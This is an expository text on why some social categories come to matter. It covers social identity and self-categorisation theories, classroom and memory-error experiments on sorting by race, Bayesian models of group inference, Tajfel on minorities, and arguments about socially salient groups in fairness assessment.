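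Defenders of the theory reply that most of these studies measured the wrong thing. Rubin and Hewstone pointed out that researchers usually asked how people feel about themselves in general, while the theory concerns how they feel at a given moment as members of a particular group. Turner denied that favouritism should quickly raise self-esteem at all, and Hornsey notes that discrimination is only one of several ways to restore a group's positive image. This reply is consistent with the 1979 theory, which already included mobility and creativity. But it makes the self-esteem motive very hard to test, because the theory would then require neither low self-esteem before favouritism nor higher self-esteem after it. Since the late 1990s researchers have mostly studied other motives, such as the wish to reduce uncertainty or to keep one's group distinct. Some groups even describe themselves by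 unflattering traits if that sets them apart.

### Self-categorisation theory

Everyone belongs to many categories at once, and social identity theory does not explain in any detail when a person thinks of themselves as a woman, a chemist or a Belgian. After Tajfel's death in 1982, Turner and colleagues took up this question and published their answer, self-categorisation theory, in the 1987 book *Rediscovering the Social Group*.

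They proposed that people can see themselves as individuals, as members of a group, or as human beings, and that none of these is the "real" self. The more people see themselves at one of these levels, the less they do so at the others. When people think in terms of a group category, they see themselves and other members less as separate individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the group, a change Turner called depersonalisation. They then tend to follow the group's norms and serve its interests. Alberto Voci (2006) found that football supporters who were thinking more in terms of the two clubs favoured their own club more, and that depersonalisation accounted for the link.

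Whether a person uses a category depends on its accessibility and fit. Accessibility is how readily the category comes to mind. It is higher when something has just brought the category up, or when the person uses it often or cares about it. Fit is how well the category matches what the person sees. One of its two parts, normative fit, is the match with expectations. Wenzel and Waldzus (2020), in *Die Theorie der Selbstkategorisierung*, illustrate it with a debate between psychologists and biologists. If a psychologist argues passionately that genes determine human behaviour, listeners are less likely to think of her as a psychologist, because they don't expect psychologists to argue that.

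Comparative fit depends on the differences among the people present. A category fits when its members differ less from one another than from everybody else. The meta-contrast ratio measures this:

meta-contrast ratio = mean difference between categories ÷ mean difference within categories.

Suppose six people hold opinions at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 on a 20-point scale and are split into two groups, one with 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 7, 8 and 9. The nine pairs with one person from each group differ by an average of 6. The six pairs within the same group differ by 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33. The ratio of the first average to the second is 6 ÷ 1.33 = 4.5. Now suppose three more people arrive, with opinions at 18, 19 and 20.

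| People present | Division into two | Mean difference between | Mean difference within | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9 | 6.00 | 1.33 | 4.5 |
| First six | 1, 2 and 3, 7, 8, 9 | 5.25 | 2.86 | 1.8 |
| All nine | 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9, 18, 19, 20 | 11.50 | 6.17 | 1.9 |
| All nine | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 18, 19, 20 | 14.00 | 3.67 | 3.8 |

Before the newcomers arrived, the people at 3 and 7 were on opposite sides. Afterwards, the best division into two groups puts them together, although neither has changed their mind.

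The ratio cannot determine how many categories people will use. With only the first six present, a division into four camps (1 and 2, 3 alone, 7 and 8, 9 alone) has a ratio of 4.6, slightly higher than the obvious division into two, though few people would see four groups there. A full prediction therefore also needs accessibility and normative fit, which are harder to quantify.

During the Kuwait crisis, shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, Alexander Haslam and colleagues asked Australians, who on the whole leaned against a war, to describe Americans. The Australians described them rather negatively when the other countries in the comparison were Australia and Britain, and more negatively when Russia and Iraq were added. By the arithmetic above, one might have expected adding Iraq to make Americans and Australians look more alike. Wenzel and Waldzus explain that the wider comparison drew attention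 to the war, on which Australians and Americans differed. Their explanation is plausible, but a theorist who can choose the dimension of comparison after seeing the results could also have explained kinder descriptions.

The two theories can also make opposite predictions. If people want their group to stand out, they should show more favouritism when a rival group is very similar, because it threatens their group's distinctness. The meta-contrast principle implies that they should show more when the other group is very different, because the division between the groups is clearer. Turner tested the effect of similarity in the 1970s with 144 male students who discussed a topic in groups of three and then rated each group's work. On some measures, they were more biased against a group from their own faculty (arts or science) than against one from the other. This was clearest when the experimenter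 had described arts students as definitely superior in verbal intelligence. When he had not, students showed no more bias against similar groups than against dissimilar ones, and sometimes less.

### Favours expected in return

No boy in Tajfel's experiments could pay himself, but each kept what the others awarded him. Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989), in *Social identity theory*, argued that this made the boys' choices a rational attempt to earn money. A boy who assumes that group members look after one another expects most of his earnings to come from his own group, so he is generous to its members in return.

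The boy's reasoning is flawed because the others made their choices privately and could not reward him for his. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, accept this and call the behaviour a quasi-strategy, meaning that people act as if they were trading favours even though no trade can take place. If so, favouritism should depend on whether other people decide what a person earns, and experimenters can change that without changing the groups.

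Rabbie and colleagues varied who controlled participants' earnings. When participants believed that only the out-group's choices would determine what they received, they favoured the out-group. Karp and colleagues kept the groups but ensured that nobody else's choices affected a participant's reward, and in-group favouritism disappeared. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a label alone makes people want their group to win.

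A 1990 experiment by Michael Diehl appears to point the other way. Participants who were told that the out-group was treating them fairly still favoured their own group. Hornsey therefore describes the evidence on reciprocity as inconsistent. But the two findings are compatible if favouritism depends mainly on the hope of generosity from one's own group. Karp and colleagues eliminated that hope, while Diehl's participants still had it and had lost only their reason to retaliate against the out-group.

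Reciprocity does not explain all in-group favouritism. Tajfel and Turner report that when participants divided money between two members of the same group, they chose larger totals for two in-group members than for two out-group members, even though a larger total for the out-group pair would have cost the in-group nothing. The hope of favours in return is a reason to be generous to the in-group, but not to withhold money from others. It also does not explain why boys in the Bristol experiments gave up points for the in-group to keep the out-group further behind.

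Many social identity theorists now accept that dependence on others matters, but they treat it as part of their own account. They argue that people who notice that their fortunes are tied together take this as a sign that they are a group. Rabbie and colleagues had distinguished social categories from social groups. They defined a social category as a set of people who share an attribute, and held that it becomes a social group only when its members depend on one another.

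### Doing what the task seems to call for

Tajfel's first explanation, in 1971, was that the boys in his experiments were following a norm. He proposed that they had learned from school and sport that groups compete, and that they applied this lesson when an experimenter put them into groups. He soon became dissatisfied with this account because it does not explain why people would follow a norm of competition when they also know a norm of fairness.

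In 1974, Harold Gerard and Michael Hoyt raised the more sceptical possibility that participants favoured their own group because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Participants often try to work out what an experimenter wants and then provide it, using cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. A boy who is told he is in the Klee group and then opens a booklet in which every recipient is labelled by group might well conclude that he is supposed to take sides.

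Tajfel and Turner replied that nobody can study the effect of groups without mentioning groups. They also cited interviews after the experiments, which found that participants had no shared idea of the right way to behave. Only a few guessed the hypothesis, and some of those did not act on it. In later studies, people behaved much the same even when the experimenter told them the hypothesis. Hornsey considers the objection settled.

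Tajfel also argued that even if a mere hint about groups does persuade people that they ought to compete, one would still have to explain why competition is so much easier to set off than the alternatives. The same hint could have led people to share equally, or to get as much money as possible out of the experimenter.

These replies work well against the idea that participants were knowingly obliging the experimenter, but less well against Tajfel's original suggestion, because people can follow a norm without being able to state it. The effect of reminders of equality shows that norms do matter. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, giving participants the impression that the out-group is immoral also increases favouritism in minimal groups. A group's own norms can even reverse the usual effect. Wenzel and Waldzus describe work by Jolanda Jetten and colleagues on groups that value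 individuality. Members of such groups can discriminate less when they are thinking of themselves as group members, because their group stands for treating people as individuals.

Norms and identity can therefore both contribute. If people who identify with a group adopt its norms, the label makes them act as members, and the norm determines whether acting as a member means favouring their own group.

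### Whether the important groups stay the same

Both of Turner's theories imply that the groups that matter are not the same everywhere, but they describe change at different speeds. In social identity theory, important divisions can last for generations because they depend on how a society ranks people and whether people accept that ranking. These divisions also differ between places. Tajfel and Turner cite evidence that skin colour mattered more in the United States than in Hong Kong, and that language was especially important to people's identity in Wales, Belgium and French Canada.

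In self-categorisation theory, the category a person uses can change within minutes. But a category that people use every day always comes to mind easily, so it doesn't need to fit a situation as closely for them to apply it. If most members of a society regularly use the same few categories, the same divisions will recur in very different situations.

According to the reciprocity account, groups matter when people expect help from fellow members, so a change in who depends on whom should change whom they favour. According to a norm account, groups matter for as long as the norms about them last. A school's rules may last a term, and a religion's may last centuries.

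None of the four accounts explains why people in one society get constant practice in sorting others by race, while people in another sort by language or religion. Tajfel and Turner did not expect psychology to explain this. They wrote that the basic analysis of social conflict must start from a society's economic, political and historical structures, and that psychological processes can then change the course of the conflict.

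## How some categories come to matter in a society

People differ in height, handedness, hair colour and many other ways. Tajfel's experiments suggest that almost any such difference could lead people to favour their own group a little, yet only a few attributes have much influence on whom people marry, hire or trust. To find out why, some psychologists have created new categories in classrooms. Others have looked for conditions in which adults stop using an old category, such as race.

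### Coloured T-shirts in the classroom

Rebecca Bigler, a developmental psychologist, has run classroom experiments of this kind since the 1990s. One setting was a six-week summer school in St. Cloud, Minnesota, according to UW–Madison, where she has been a visiting professor. Each child received a randomly assigned T-shirt in one of two colours and wore it as a "work shirt". Some teachers used the colours all the time, while others ignored them.

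Patterson and Bigler (2006), in *Preschool Children's Attention to Environmental Messages about Groups*, sum up the studies published between 1995 and 2001. Children came to favour their own shirt colour when teachers labelled them by it and organised the classroom around it. They did not become biased when teachers ignored the shirts, even though everybody could see who wore which colour. Visible differences also mattered, because children did not become biased about groups they could not tell apart by sight.

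*When Groups Are Not Created Equal* (Bigler, Spears Brown and Markell, 2001) added a difference in status between the groups, in a study of 91 children aged 7 to 12. Bigler told Michigan Radio (2013) that the researchers put up posters supposedly showing the previous year's class, in which children in blue had won every spelling bee and maths quiz, read the most books and behaved best. Children ignored the posters if their teachers ignored the shirt colours. If teachers emphasised the colours, children in the successful group became "exceptionally biased". The inequality was visible in both kinds of classroom, but it affected children's attitudes only where adults also treated the groups as important.

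Patterson and Bigler then studied 87 children aged 3 to 5 who wore red or blue shirts for three weeks at two childcare centres in Texas. In three classrooms, teachers greeted the "Blues and Reds", put coloured labels on the children's storage spaces and lined them up by colour. These teachers treated both groups equally and allowed no competition. Teachers in four other classrooms never mentioned the colours.

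| Children's answers | Teachers used the colours | Teachers ignored the colours |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of own group (1 to 4) | 3.00 | 2.53 |
| Happiness with own group (1 to 4) | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Would choose the same group again | 57% | 45% |
| Thought a new child would choose their group | 65% | 71% |

Children preferred classmates and strangers who wore their own colour only if their teachers used the colours. But whether or not their teachers did, children expected their own group to win a race and draw the best pictures, and preferred toys that the experimenter described as their group's favourites. Colour did not affect whom they played with.

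The evidence that teachers made a difference at this age is fairly weak. Patterson and Bigler had predicted that bias would be greater where teachers used the colours, so they used one-sided tests, which make a predicted difference easier to confirm. They found four such differences, in importance, happiness, preference for classmates and preference for strangers. Only the difference in happiness would pass the usual two-sided test.

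*Consequences of "minimal" group affiliations in children* (Dunham, Baron and Carey, 2011) found that children favoured a randomly assigned group even when the experimenter gave the groups no names, so children don't need weeks of labelling by a teacher to form a preference. In the Texas classrooms where teachers ignored the colours, adults had still given each child a shirt and explained that they would wear it every day. That may have been enough to suggest to very young children that the colours mattered. The older children at summer school seem to have needed more persuasion.

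### What draws children's attention to a category

Bigler and Lynn Liben drew on these experiments for a theory of how children come to hold stereotypes and prejudices, which they set out in *Developmental intergroup theory* (2007). They list four conditions that make children treat an attribute as important:

- Children can easily see the difference.
- One group is much smaller than the other, so its members stand out.
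- Adults name the groups or use them to organise activities.
- People live, work or play separately by group, even if nobody comments on it.

Once an attribute becomes important to children, they sort the people they meet by it. They then form beliefs about each group, partly from what adults say and partly from what they notice, such as which group holds which jobs. They also tend to assume that members of a group are alike in unseen ways, and to prefer their own group.

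According to the theory, adults can make a category important without expressing any prejudice. Patterson and Bigler give the example of a teacher who rotates chores fairly between the sexes and announces that it is the girls' turn to move the heavy tables. Children are trying to work out which differences between people matter, and the teacher has told them that sex does. The announcement would do no harm, and might even help, if children only copied adults' stereotypes. But children's attitudes rarely match those of the adults around them, which is hard to explain if they learn prejudice mainly by imitation.

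Separation can also sustain itself. *Studying the Same-Gender Preference as a Defining Feature of Cultural Contexts* describes how practices that distinguish boys from girls reduce contact between them, so each sex learns less about how the other behaves and what it expects.

In many schools and neighbourhoods, race meets all four conditions, and sex meets all but the condition of size, because the sexes are usually about equal in number. Left-handedness meets the condition of size, but teachers don't line children up by it. The theory does not explain how adults came to use race or sex, because its experiments began with adults choosing which colours to use.

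### Measuring categories through memory errors

Adults may not know which categories they use, and may not admit it if they do. In 1978 Shelley Taylor and colleagues introduced a method that avoids asking them, which psychologists call "who said what". Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, describe the usual procedure. Participants watch a conversation among eight people, shown as a series of photographs with a comment under each, and try to form an impression of the speakers. They then take a surprise test, matching each of about 24 comments to the person who made it. They make many mistakes, which show how they sorted the speakers. Someone who sorted them by sex will more often confuse a woman with another woman than with a man.

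Researchers can measure two categories at once. Suppose the speakers belong to two teams of four, each with two black and two white men. When a participant names the wrong man, only one of the seven wrong answers has the same race and team as the right one, while two wrong answers fit each of the other three descriptions. To correct for this, researchers have usually halved the counts of those three kinds of error. A participant who made 16 errors might have these results:

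| Wrong man chosen | Errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, same race | 4 | 4 |
| Same team, other race | 4 | 2 |
| Other team, same race | 6 | 3 |
| Other team, other race | 2 | 1 |

The race score is the number of corrected errors within a race minus the number between races, or (4 + 3) − (2 + 1) = 4. The team score is (4 + 2) − (3 + 1) = 2. This participant used both categories, but race more than team. Someone who guessed at random would score about zero on both.

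Studies with this method found that people sort strangers by sex, age and race without being told to. To try to reduce sorting by race, researchers changed the topic of conversation, the instructions and how much else participants had to think about. These changes reduced racial stereotyping, but almost none reduced the sorting itself. Many psychologists concluded that people automatically register a stranger's race in every situation.

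### Whether people can stop sorting by race

Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, doubted this on evolutionary grounds. Early humans travelled on foot and rarely moved more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone whom people today would consider a different race. The mind could not have evolved to notice a difference that people did not encounter. But early humans did need to know who would side with whom in a fight. Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people track alliances and any visible feature that helps to predict them. Where race predicts whom people live and work with, people sort others by race because it seems to show whose side someone is on.

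If this view is right, people will sort others less by race when race stops predicting alliances and something else predicts them better. Kurzban and colleagues showed participants an argument between members of two basketball teams that had fought the season before. Each team had two black and two white players. In one condition, all the players wore the same colour, so participants could work out the teams only from what the players said. In the other condition, one team wore grey and one wore yellow.

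Participants watched the argument for less than four minutes. When the shirts were all alike, they sorted people by team, but more strongly by race. When the shirts showed team colours, participants sorted more strongly by team than by race, and less by race than those who had seen identical shirts. In a second pair of experiments with different photographs, team colours reduced sorting by race even more, to a level that was not statistically detectable.

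In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the experiment online with 463 Americans, after publicly registering their method and standard for success. They also collected the results of an earlier attempt by David Johnson and Joseph Cesario, in which the drop was not statistically significant. The table gives average race scores.

| Study | Participants | All shirts alike | Team colours | Drop |
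|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues, first pair | 107 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 39% |
| Kurzban and colleagues, second pair | 103 | 1.86 | 0.37 | 80% |
| Johnson and Cesario | 175 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 22% |
| Voorspoels and colleagues | 463 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 30% |

The replication barely met its registered standard. Voorspoels and colleagues found very weak evidence that team colours reduce sorting by race, as their data were 1.8 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the hypothesis of no effect. They found overwhelming evidence that team colours increase sorting by team. Participants who saw team colours still clearly sorted by race, so race was not "erased".

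A problem with the scoring makes all these figures less certain. Bor (2018), in *Correcting for base rates in multidimensional “Who said what?” experiments*, simulated more than 175,000 experiments and showed that halving the errors before adding them up gives biased results, which can produce an effect where there is none or hide a real one.

David Pietraszewski accepts the alliance explanation, but in *The correct way to test the hypothesis* (2021) he points out a more basic flaw in the experiment. Both of the original conditions had mixed-race teams, and participants could work out the teams in each. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding shirt colours, while the claim was about the effect of learning that race does not predict alliances. To test the claim, researchers need a comparison condition with no teams. By his account, nobody had noticed this in more than a thousand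 citations of the original paper.

He ran that comparison with 396 students in California and an improved correction for errors. In the baseline condition, players wore the same two shirt colours and made similarly hostile remarks, but nothing suggested that they belonged to teams. He repeated each condition with mixed-sex teams to see whether sorting by sex would fall as well. The effect sizes below are on a scale from 0 (no sorting) to 1 (the maximum).

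| Condition | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Football teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, with shirt colours still visible in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Sorting by race fell in all three team conditions, and it fell more than sorting by sex did. It disappeared in the last condition, where participants could see the shirts during the test, but this is the least trustworthy of the three results. Participants could match a comment that sounded like one team to that team's colour without remembering how they had sorted the speakers. Pietraszewski included this condition to see how much difference the visible shirts made. In the other two conditions, participants still sorted strongly by race.

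The effect also occurs without hostility. An earlier study by Pietraszewski and colleagues used a friendly conversation between volunteers for two charities, Habitat for Humanity and Partners in Health, all dressed in identical grey shirts. Participants sorted the speakers by charity and relied less on race, in some cases not at all, while sorting by sex did not change.

These studies give good evidence that people's use of race to categorize others depends partly on what race seems to predict about loyalties. They do not test the evolutionary explanation behind the prediction, since people could also learn to track alliances during their own lives. They also do not show that the change lasts. Participants return to a society where race may still predict who lives next door to whom, a connection Kurzban and colleagues attribute to history.

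### Groups that seem united and groups that seem natural

People may also treat a category as important because they believe its members form a real unit or share an underlying nature. Psychologists have studied both beliefs.

In 1958 Donald Campbell gave the name "entitativity" to the degree to which a collection of people seems to be a single thing. He thought that people judge this partly from how close together the members are, how similar they are and whether the same things happen to them. In 2000 Brian Lickel and colleagues asked students in the United States and Poland to rate 40 groups for unity and for eight other properties, including size, duration, similarity and how much the members interact. The students also sorted the groups into piles of similar ones. Both samples distinguished four general types:

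| Type | Example | Perceived unity |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy groups | A family | High |
| Task groups | A jury | High |
| Social categories | Women | Moderate |
| Loose associations | People waiting at a bus stop | Low |

Interaction among members was the property most closely related to perceived unity. Millions of women will never meet one another, so it makes sense that students saw women as less of a unit than a jury. But sex affects how a society treats people far more than jury service does, so perceived unity cannot be the main reason some categories come to matter in a society.

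Essentialism is a better candidate. Patterson and Bigler describe it as the belief that members of a category share important invisible properties that cause the similarities people can see. In research by Lawrence Hirschfeld, for example, children who heard people called "Black" inferred that those people shared a blood type, and that it differed from the blood type of people called "White". Labels seem to encourage such beliefs about people and other natural things, but not about manufactured objects.

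Also in 2000, Nick Haslam and colleagues had people rate 40 social categories on nine aspects of essentialism. The ratings formed two largely independent dimensions. One was naturalness, which combined beliefs that a category is biological, has sharp boundaries, has existed throughout history, has features every member must have and is impossible to leave. Race and sex ranked high on it. The other resembled Campbell's unity and combined beliefs that members are alike, that membership reveals a lot about a person and rules out belonging to other categories, and that a deeper reality lies beneath the surface.

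Categories that ranked high on the second dimension tended to have low social status, especially if people also saw them as natural. The ratings cannot show why. People might look down on a group because they think its members are all the same underneath, or they might come to believe this because it makes the group's low status seem deserved. Either way, believing that membership is natural and permanent can help a category last, because it gives people a reason to treat members' descendants as members too.

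### Inferring groups from who agrees with whom

Some recent research uses mathematics to describe how people could discover groups that nobody has named. Gershman and Cikara, in *Social Structure Learning* (2020), propose that people observe others' choices and work out which hidden groups would best explain them. Their model uses Bayes' rule:

P(grouping | choices) ∝ P(choices | grouping) × P(grouping).

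The left side is how confident an observer should be in a particular grouping after seeing people's choices. It is proportional (∝) to the product of the likelihood and the prior. The likelihood, P(choices | grouping), is how probable the choices would be if that grouping were correct, and it is higher when members of the same group choose alike. The prior, P(grouping), is how plausible the grouping was before the observer saw any choices.

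Without a prior that favours few groups, an observer could end up putting almost everyone in a tiny group of their own, because small groups can be very uniform. Gershman and Cikara use a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. They imagine people entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, where each newcomer is more likely to join a table that already has many people. If the nth person arrives and a table has m people, the probabilities are

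P(join that table) = m ÷ (n − 1 + α)
P(start a new table) = α ÷ (n − 1 + α).

The number α sets how readily an observer expects new groups. With α = 1, the second person joins the first with probability 1/2, and a third joins a table of two with probability 2/3. All three therefore sit together with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and each of the other four groupings has probability 1/6.

Suppose A and B always give the same answer to yes-or-no political questions, and C always gives the opposite answer. To calculate the likelihood, assume that each group has its own tendency to answer yes to a question, and that before seeing any answers, the observer considers every tendency from 0% to 100% equally likely.

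| Grouping | Before any answers | Likelihood of one question's answers | After 1 question | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 33% | 1/12 | 27% | 8% | under 1% |
| A with B, C alone | 17% | 1/6 | 27% | 64% | 90% |
| A with C, B alone | 17% | 1/12 | 13% | 4% | under 1% |
| B with C, A alone | 17% | 1/12 | 13% | 4% | under 1% |
| All separate | 17% | 1/8 | 20% | 20% | 9% |

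After one question, the observer cannot tell whether A, B and C form a single group or whether A and B belong together and C is separate. After eight questions, the observer clearly favours the second grouping. The model can also be used to infer the number of groups, which could not be determined from the meta-contrast ratio.

If people reason in this way, a third person's opinions should affect how they feel about the other two. Lau, Gershman and Cikara (2020), in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, had volunteers learn the political views of three other people, A, B and C, and then choose whether to side with A or B on an unknown issue. Suppose a volunteer agrees equally often with A and B, but C often agrees with both B and the volunteer. A volunteer who considered only how similar each person was to them would have no reason to prefer B, but one looking for groups would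 tend to group themselves with B and C. C's views did influence the volunteers' choices, as the model predicts.

An observer's expectations about the number of groups can also change with experience. At 14 months, children who prefer crackers will offer crackers to an adult who has just shown that they like broccoli, as if everyone belonged to one group with one taste. By 18 months, they understand that tastes differ. Researchers have taught this to 14-month-olds by showing them several adults with different preferences. Gershman and Cikara's explanation is that the children learn that α is higher than they had assumed.

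They treat race, sex and age as groupings that people meet so often that their prior probability is high. People may therefore start by grouping strangers by skin colour when they know nothing else about them, then group them differently after seeing how they behave, much as in the basketball studies. An observer who seldom sees anything but skin colour will have little reason to change the grouping.

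Familiar categories also survive because people can treat those who don't fit as exceptions. In *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating* (2025), Martinez, Krasner and colleagues ran seven experiments in which participants learned the political positions of several people, one of whom disagreed with the others to varying degrees. When that person differed on up to 25% of positions, participants tended to see a subgroup within the group. At 50% or more, they put the person outside the group. In the researchers' model, someone outside the group no longer affects beliefs about it, so a person who contradicts a stereotype completely may change it less than someone who contradicts it moderately. The evidence for this prediction was mixed. It held in only two experiments on the planned measure, participants' confidence in their beliefs, but in most experiments on a measure the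 researchers chose after seeing the data.

The model describes how an observer can find groups in people's behaviour, but that behaviour already reflects how their society treats them. If employers keep migrants in the same few jobs, migrants may vote alike and live in the same streets, and an observer who concludes that they form a group will be right. But the observer might then attribute their similarity to something in the migrants themselves and overlook what the employers did.

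### What makes a set of people a minority

Tajfel began with how a society treats people. *The Social Psychology of Minorities* (Tajfel, 1978), written for the human rights organisation Minority Rights Group, adopts a definition by the anthropologists Charles Wagley and Marvin Harris. Under this definition, minorities are subordinate parts of a society with physical or cultural traits that the dominant groups look down on. Their members are conscious of being a unit because of those traits and the disadvantages that follow, tend to marry one another, and pass membership on to their children. A group's size has almost no bearing on whether it is a minority in this sense. Black South Africans under apartheid were one although they outnumbered whites. Afrikaners were few, but they met at most the condition about marriage.

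Some sociologists distinguished sharply between a true group, which has its own rules and organisation, and a mere category, such as red-haired people. Tajfel thought that a category could slowly become a group. He had helped to run an essay competition for African, Asian and West Indian students in Britain. Many of the West Indians had expected to fit in easily in the "mother country", whose language and schooling they shared. They had not arrived as an organised group or thought of their colour as a barrier. But British people treated them as different because of it, and some wrote that their black consciousness was born in Britain. Tajfel wrote that black skin had acquired this importance and that red hair had not, at least not yet. He believed that any shared characteristic could in principle acquire it.

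Tajfel illustrated the difference with newspaper reports. A newspaper might well have written that "a Pakistani" was helping the police with their enquiries, but would hardly have written the same of "a fat man". Readers thought being Pakistani told them something about the person and about other Pakistanis. Being fat could cause someone great difficulty, but in Tajfel's view people did not use it to draw conclusions about fat people as a class. The example is now dated, since many people do assume that fat people are lazy, and campaigners now organise against weight discrimination. This change fits his claim that a category can acquire social meaning.

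Tajfel thought that three beliefs help people to see themselves as a separate minority:

- They cannot easily leave. A member who becomes a doctor or a factory manager will still count as a member in other people's eyes.
- Membership has much the same social consequences for all or most members, whatever they are like as individuals.
- Members themselves believe that they have something in common that sets them apart.

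The first belief can persist even when a few members succeed. Tajfel noted that both sides tend to regard such people as surprising exceptions, so their success changes little for everyone else. Martinez and colleagues later found something similar when participants put an untypical person outside the group.

Outsiders can impose a minority identity, as they did on the West Indian students. Other minorities, including many religious ones, already have a tradition of separateness, which outside treatment then reinforces. Others want to give up some of their differences and merge with the people around them. Scots in England and Catholics in Britain could largely do so, and Tajfel expected the boundaries around them to weaken. When a majority resists, people who wanted to merge may instead form a stronger common identity.

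A group's position also depends on which society one looks at. French speakers were a minority in Canada, but in Quebec they were becoming a dominant majority. Tajfel observed that this was creating problems for recent immigrants to Quebec who had arrived speaking neither French nor English and had chosen to learn English.

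## The case for protecting groups that carry social meaning

Suppose one bank turns down recent migrants more often than other applicants. At a second bank, a programming error does the same to people whose reference number ends in 7, and the two gaps are equally large. Most people would find the first gap worse. Many writers on discrimination agree, and their reasons fit together into one argument:

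1. Perceived membership in some groups affects how people treat one another in many different settings.
2. Disadvantages that follow the same line in many settings add up and help to keep a social hierarchy in place.
3. A disparity along such a line therefore does more harm than an equal disparity along a line that nobody uses.

On this view, fairness criteria should compare the groups that a society already treats differently. The argument depends on claims about how societies work and on the moral premise that decision-makers ought to avoid this kind of harm.

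### Groups that matter in many settings

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gave the most widely used definition of a socially salient group in 2013. According to Holroyd, in *The social psychology of discrimination*, a group is salient in his sense if perceived membership matters to "the structure of social interactions across a wide range of social contexts". In his account of discrimination, a person discriminates against someone by treating them worse than another because of their membership in a socially salient group. Acts of that kind must also tend to leave the group's members worse off, or the act must come from hostility or a belief that they are inferior.

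Race, sex and religion meet the definition because they have long influenced hiring, policing, university admissions and much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* points out that eye colour and star signs do not meet it. A restaurant owner might refuse to serve Scorpios, but a Scorpio can still expect ordinary treatment from landlords, banks and the police.

*Relative notions of fairness* makes the same point with left-handedness, distinguishing three levels of unfair treatment. A single hiring manager may be prejudiced. A whole occupation may be closed to a group, as engineering has been to women in some places. Or a trait may shape people's position throughout society, so that those who have it lose opportunities in education, work, credit and housing. If one employer or even one profession rejected left-handed applicants, that would be arbitrary and probably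 irrational, but handedness would deserve special concern only if it began to determine people's overall position in society.

In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), the American law professor Owen Fiss had similarly distinguished a social group from a mere class of people, such as those who happen to reach the same street corner at the same moment. A social group has an identity that outlasts its current members, and people partly explain who they are by belonging to it. Each member's standing also depends partly on the group's. Fiss wanted courts applying the constitutional guarantee of equal protection to ask whether a law worsens or perpetuates the low position of a specially disadvantaged group. By this he meant a social group that has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power.

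Young explains in *Status Inequality and Social Groups* that Fiss took equal protection to mean equality of status and rejected the reading based on nondiscrimination, which treats equality as a formal or procedural matter. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of a group is less demanding than Fiss's because it requires only that people act on perceived membership, whether or not the members form any kind of unit.

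The two definitions also differ on whether advantaged groups count. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition covers men as well as women, since both are socially salient groups, while Fiss reserved special protection for disadvantaged groups. Most fairness criteria resemble Lippert-Rasmussen's approach, because a formula that requires equal rates for men and women is violated whichever rate is lower. Someone who accepts the argument about hierarchy could still use such a formula to find disparities, then treat a gap that adds to an existing disadvantage as more serious than one that reduces it.

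### How disadvantages add up

A small disadvantage can become large if people meet it repeatedly. Suppose that someone needs a place at a good school, a first job, a flat, a loan and a promotion, one after another. Most people have an 80% chance at each stage, while members of one group have a 72% chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9, so every one of the five decisions passes the common test that the ratio be at least 0.8. But the chance of getting through all five is

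0.80⁵ = 33% for most people, and 0.72⁵ = 19% for members of the group.

The ratio is now 0.59. People whose loan reference number ends in 7 might face the same 72% chance at the bank, but schools and landlords never see the number, so this group's ratio over all five stages remains 0.9. An auditor who looked only at the bank would find the two groups in the same position.

This calculation still understates the problem if one refusal makes the next more likely. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that inequality does extra damage when it follows the lines between socially salient groups. He calls this patterned inequality. Drawing on earlier work, he describes three ways it sustains itself, using race in the United States as his main example.

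The first is the self-confirming stereotype. If a visible trait goes along with a less visible one, such as training, employers have a reason to use the visible trait as a stand-in. People with that trait learn that employers will doubt them whatever they do, so they gain less from training and fewer of them get it. The employers' belief is then accurate and they keep acting on it, so the cycle can continue without anyone making a mistake or disliking anyone.

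Social isolation makes the cycle worse. Where friendships and neighbourhoods divide along racial lines, people without good jobs mostly know others without them. They and their children therefore have fewer contacts who could help them find good jobs, and each person's setback also hurts the prospects of the people they know.

When a group is stigmatised, observers who associate it with crime will interpret ambiguous behaviour by its members as criminal, and the wider public may regard its problems as normal or deserved. Eidelson associates the response to crack cocaine in Black communities with blame and punishment, and contrasts it with the response to opioids in white communities.

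These mechanisms do not work equally for every group. Eidelson notes that women are much less isolated from men than Black Americans are from white Americans, and that parents usually pass their race, but not their sex, to all their children. He thinks stereotypes and people's responses to them are still why women continue to tend to hold lower-status jobs. *Relative notions of fairness* likewise treats inheritance as an additional danger, because children in families that have lost opportunities start life with fewer, even before anyone discriminates against them.

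### Why accurate predictions can still do harm

If patterned inequality is harmful in itself, as Eidelson argues, an automated decision system can contribute to it without being biased or inaccurate. Members of a disadvantaged group have had fewer chances to acquire skills and savings, so an employer who predicted performance perfectly and hired only the best performers would still hire few of them. The people hired would mostly come from other groups and would gain further advantages, so the pattern would continue.

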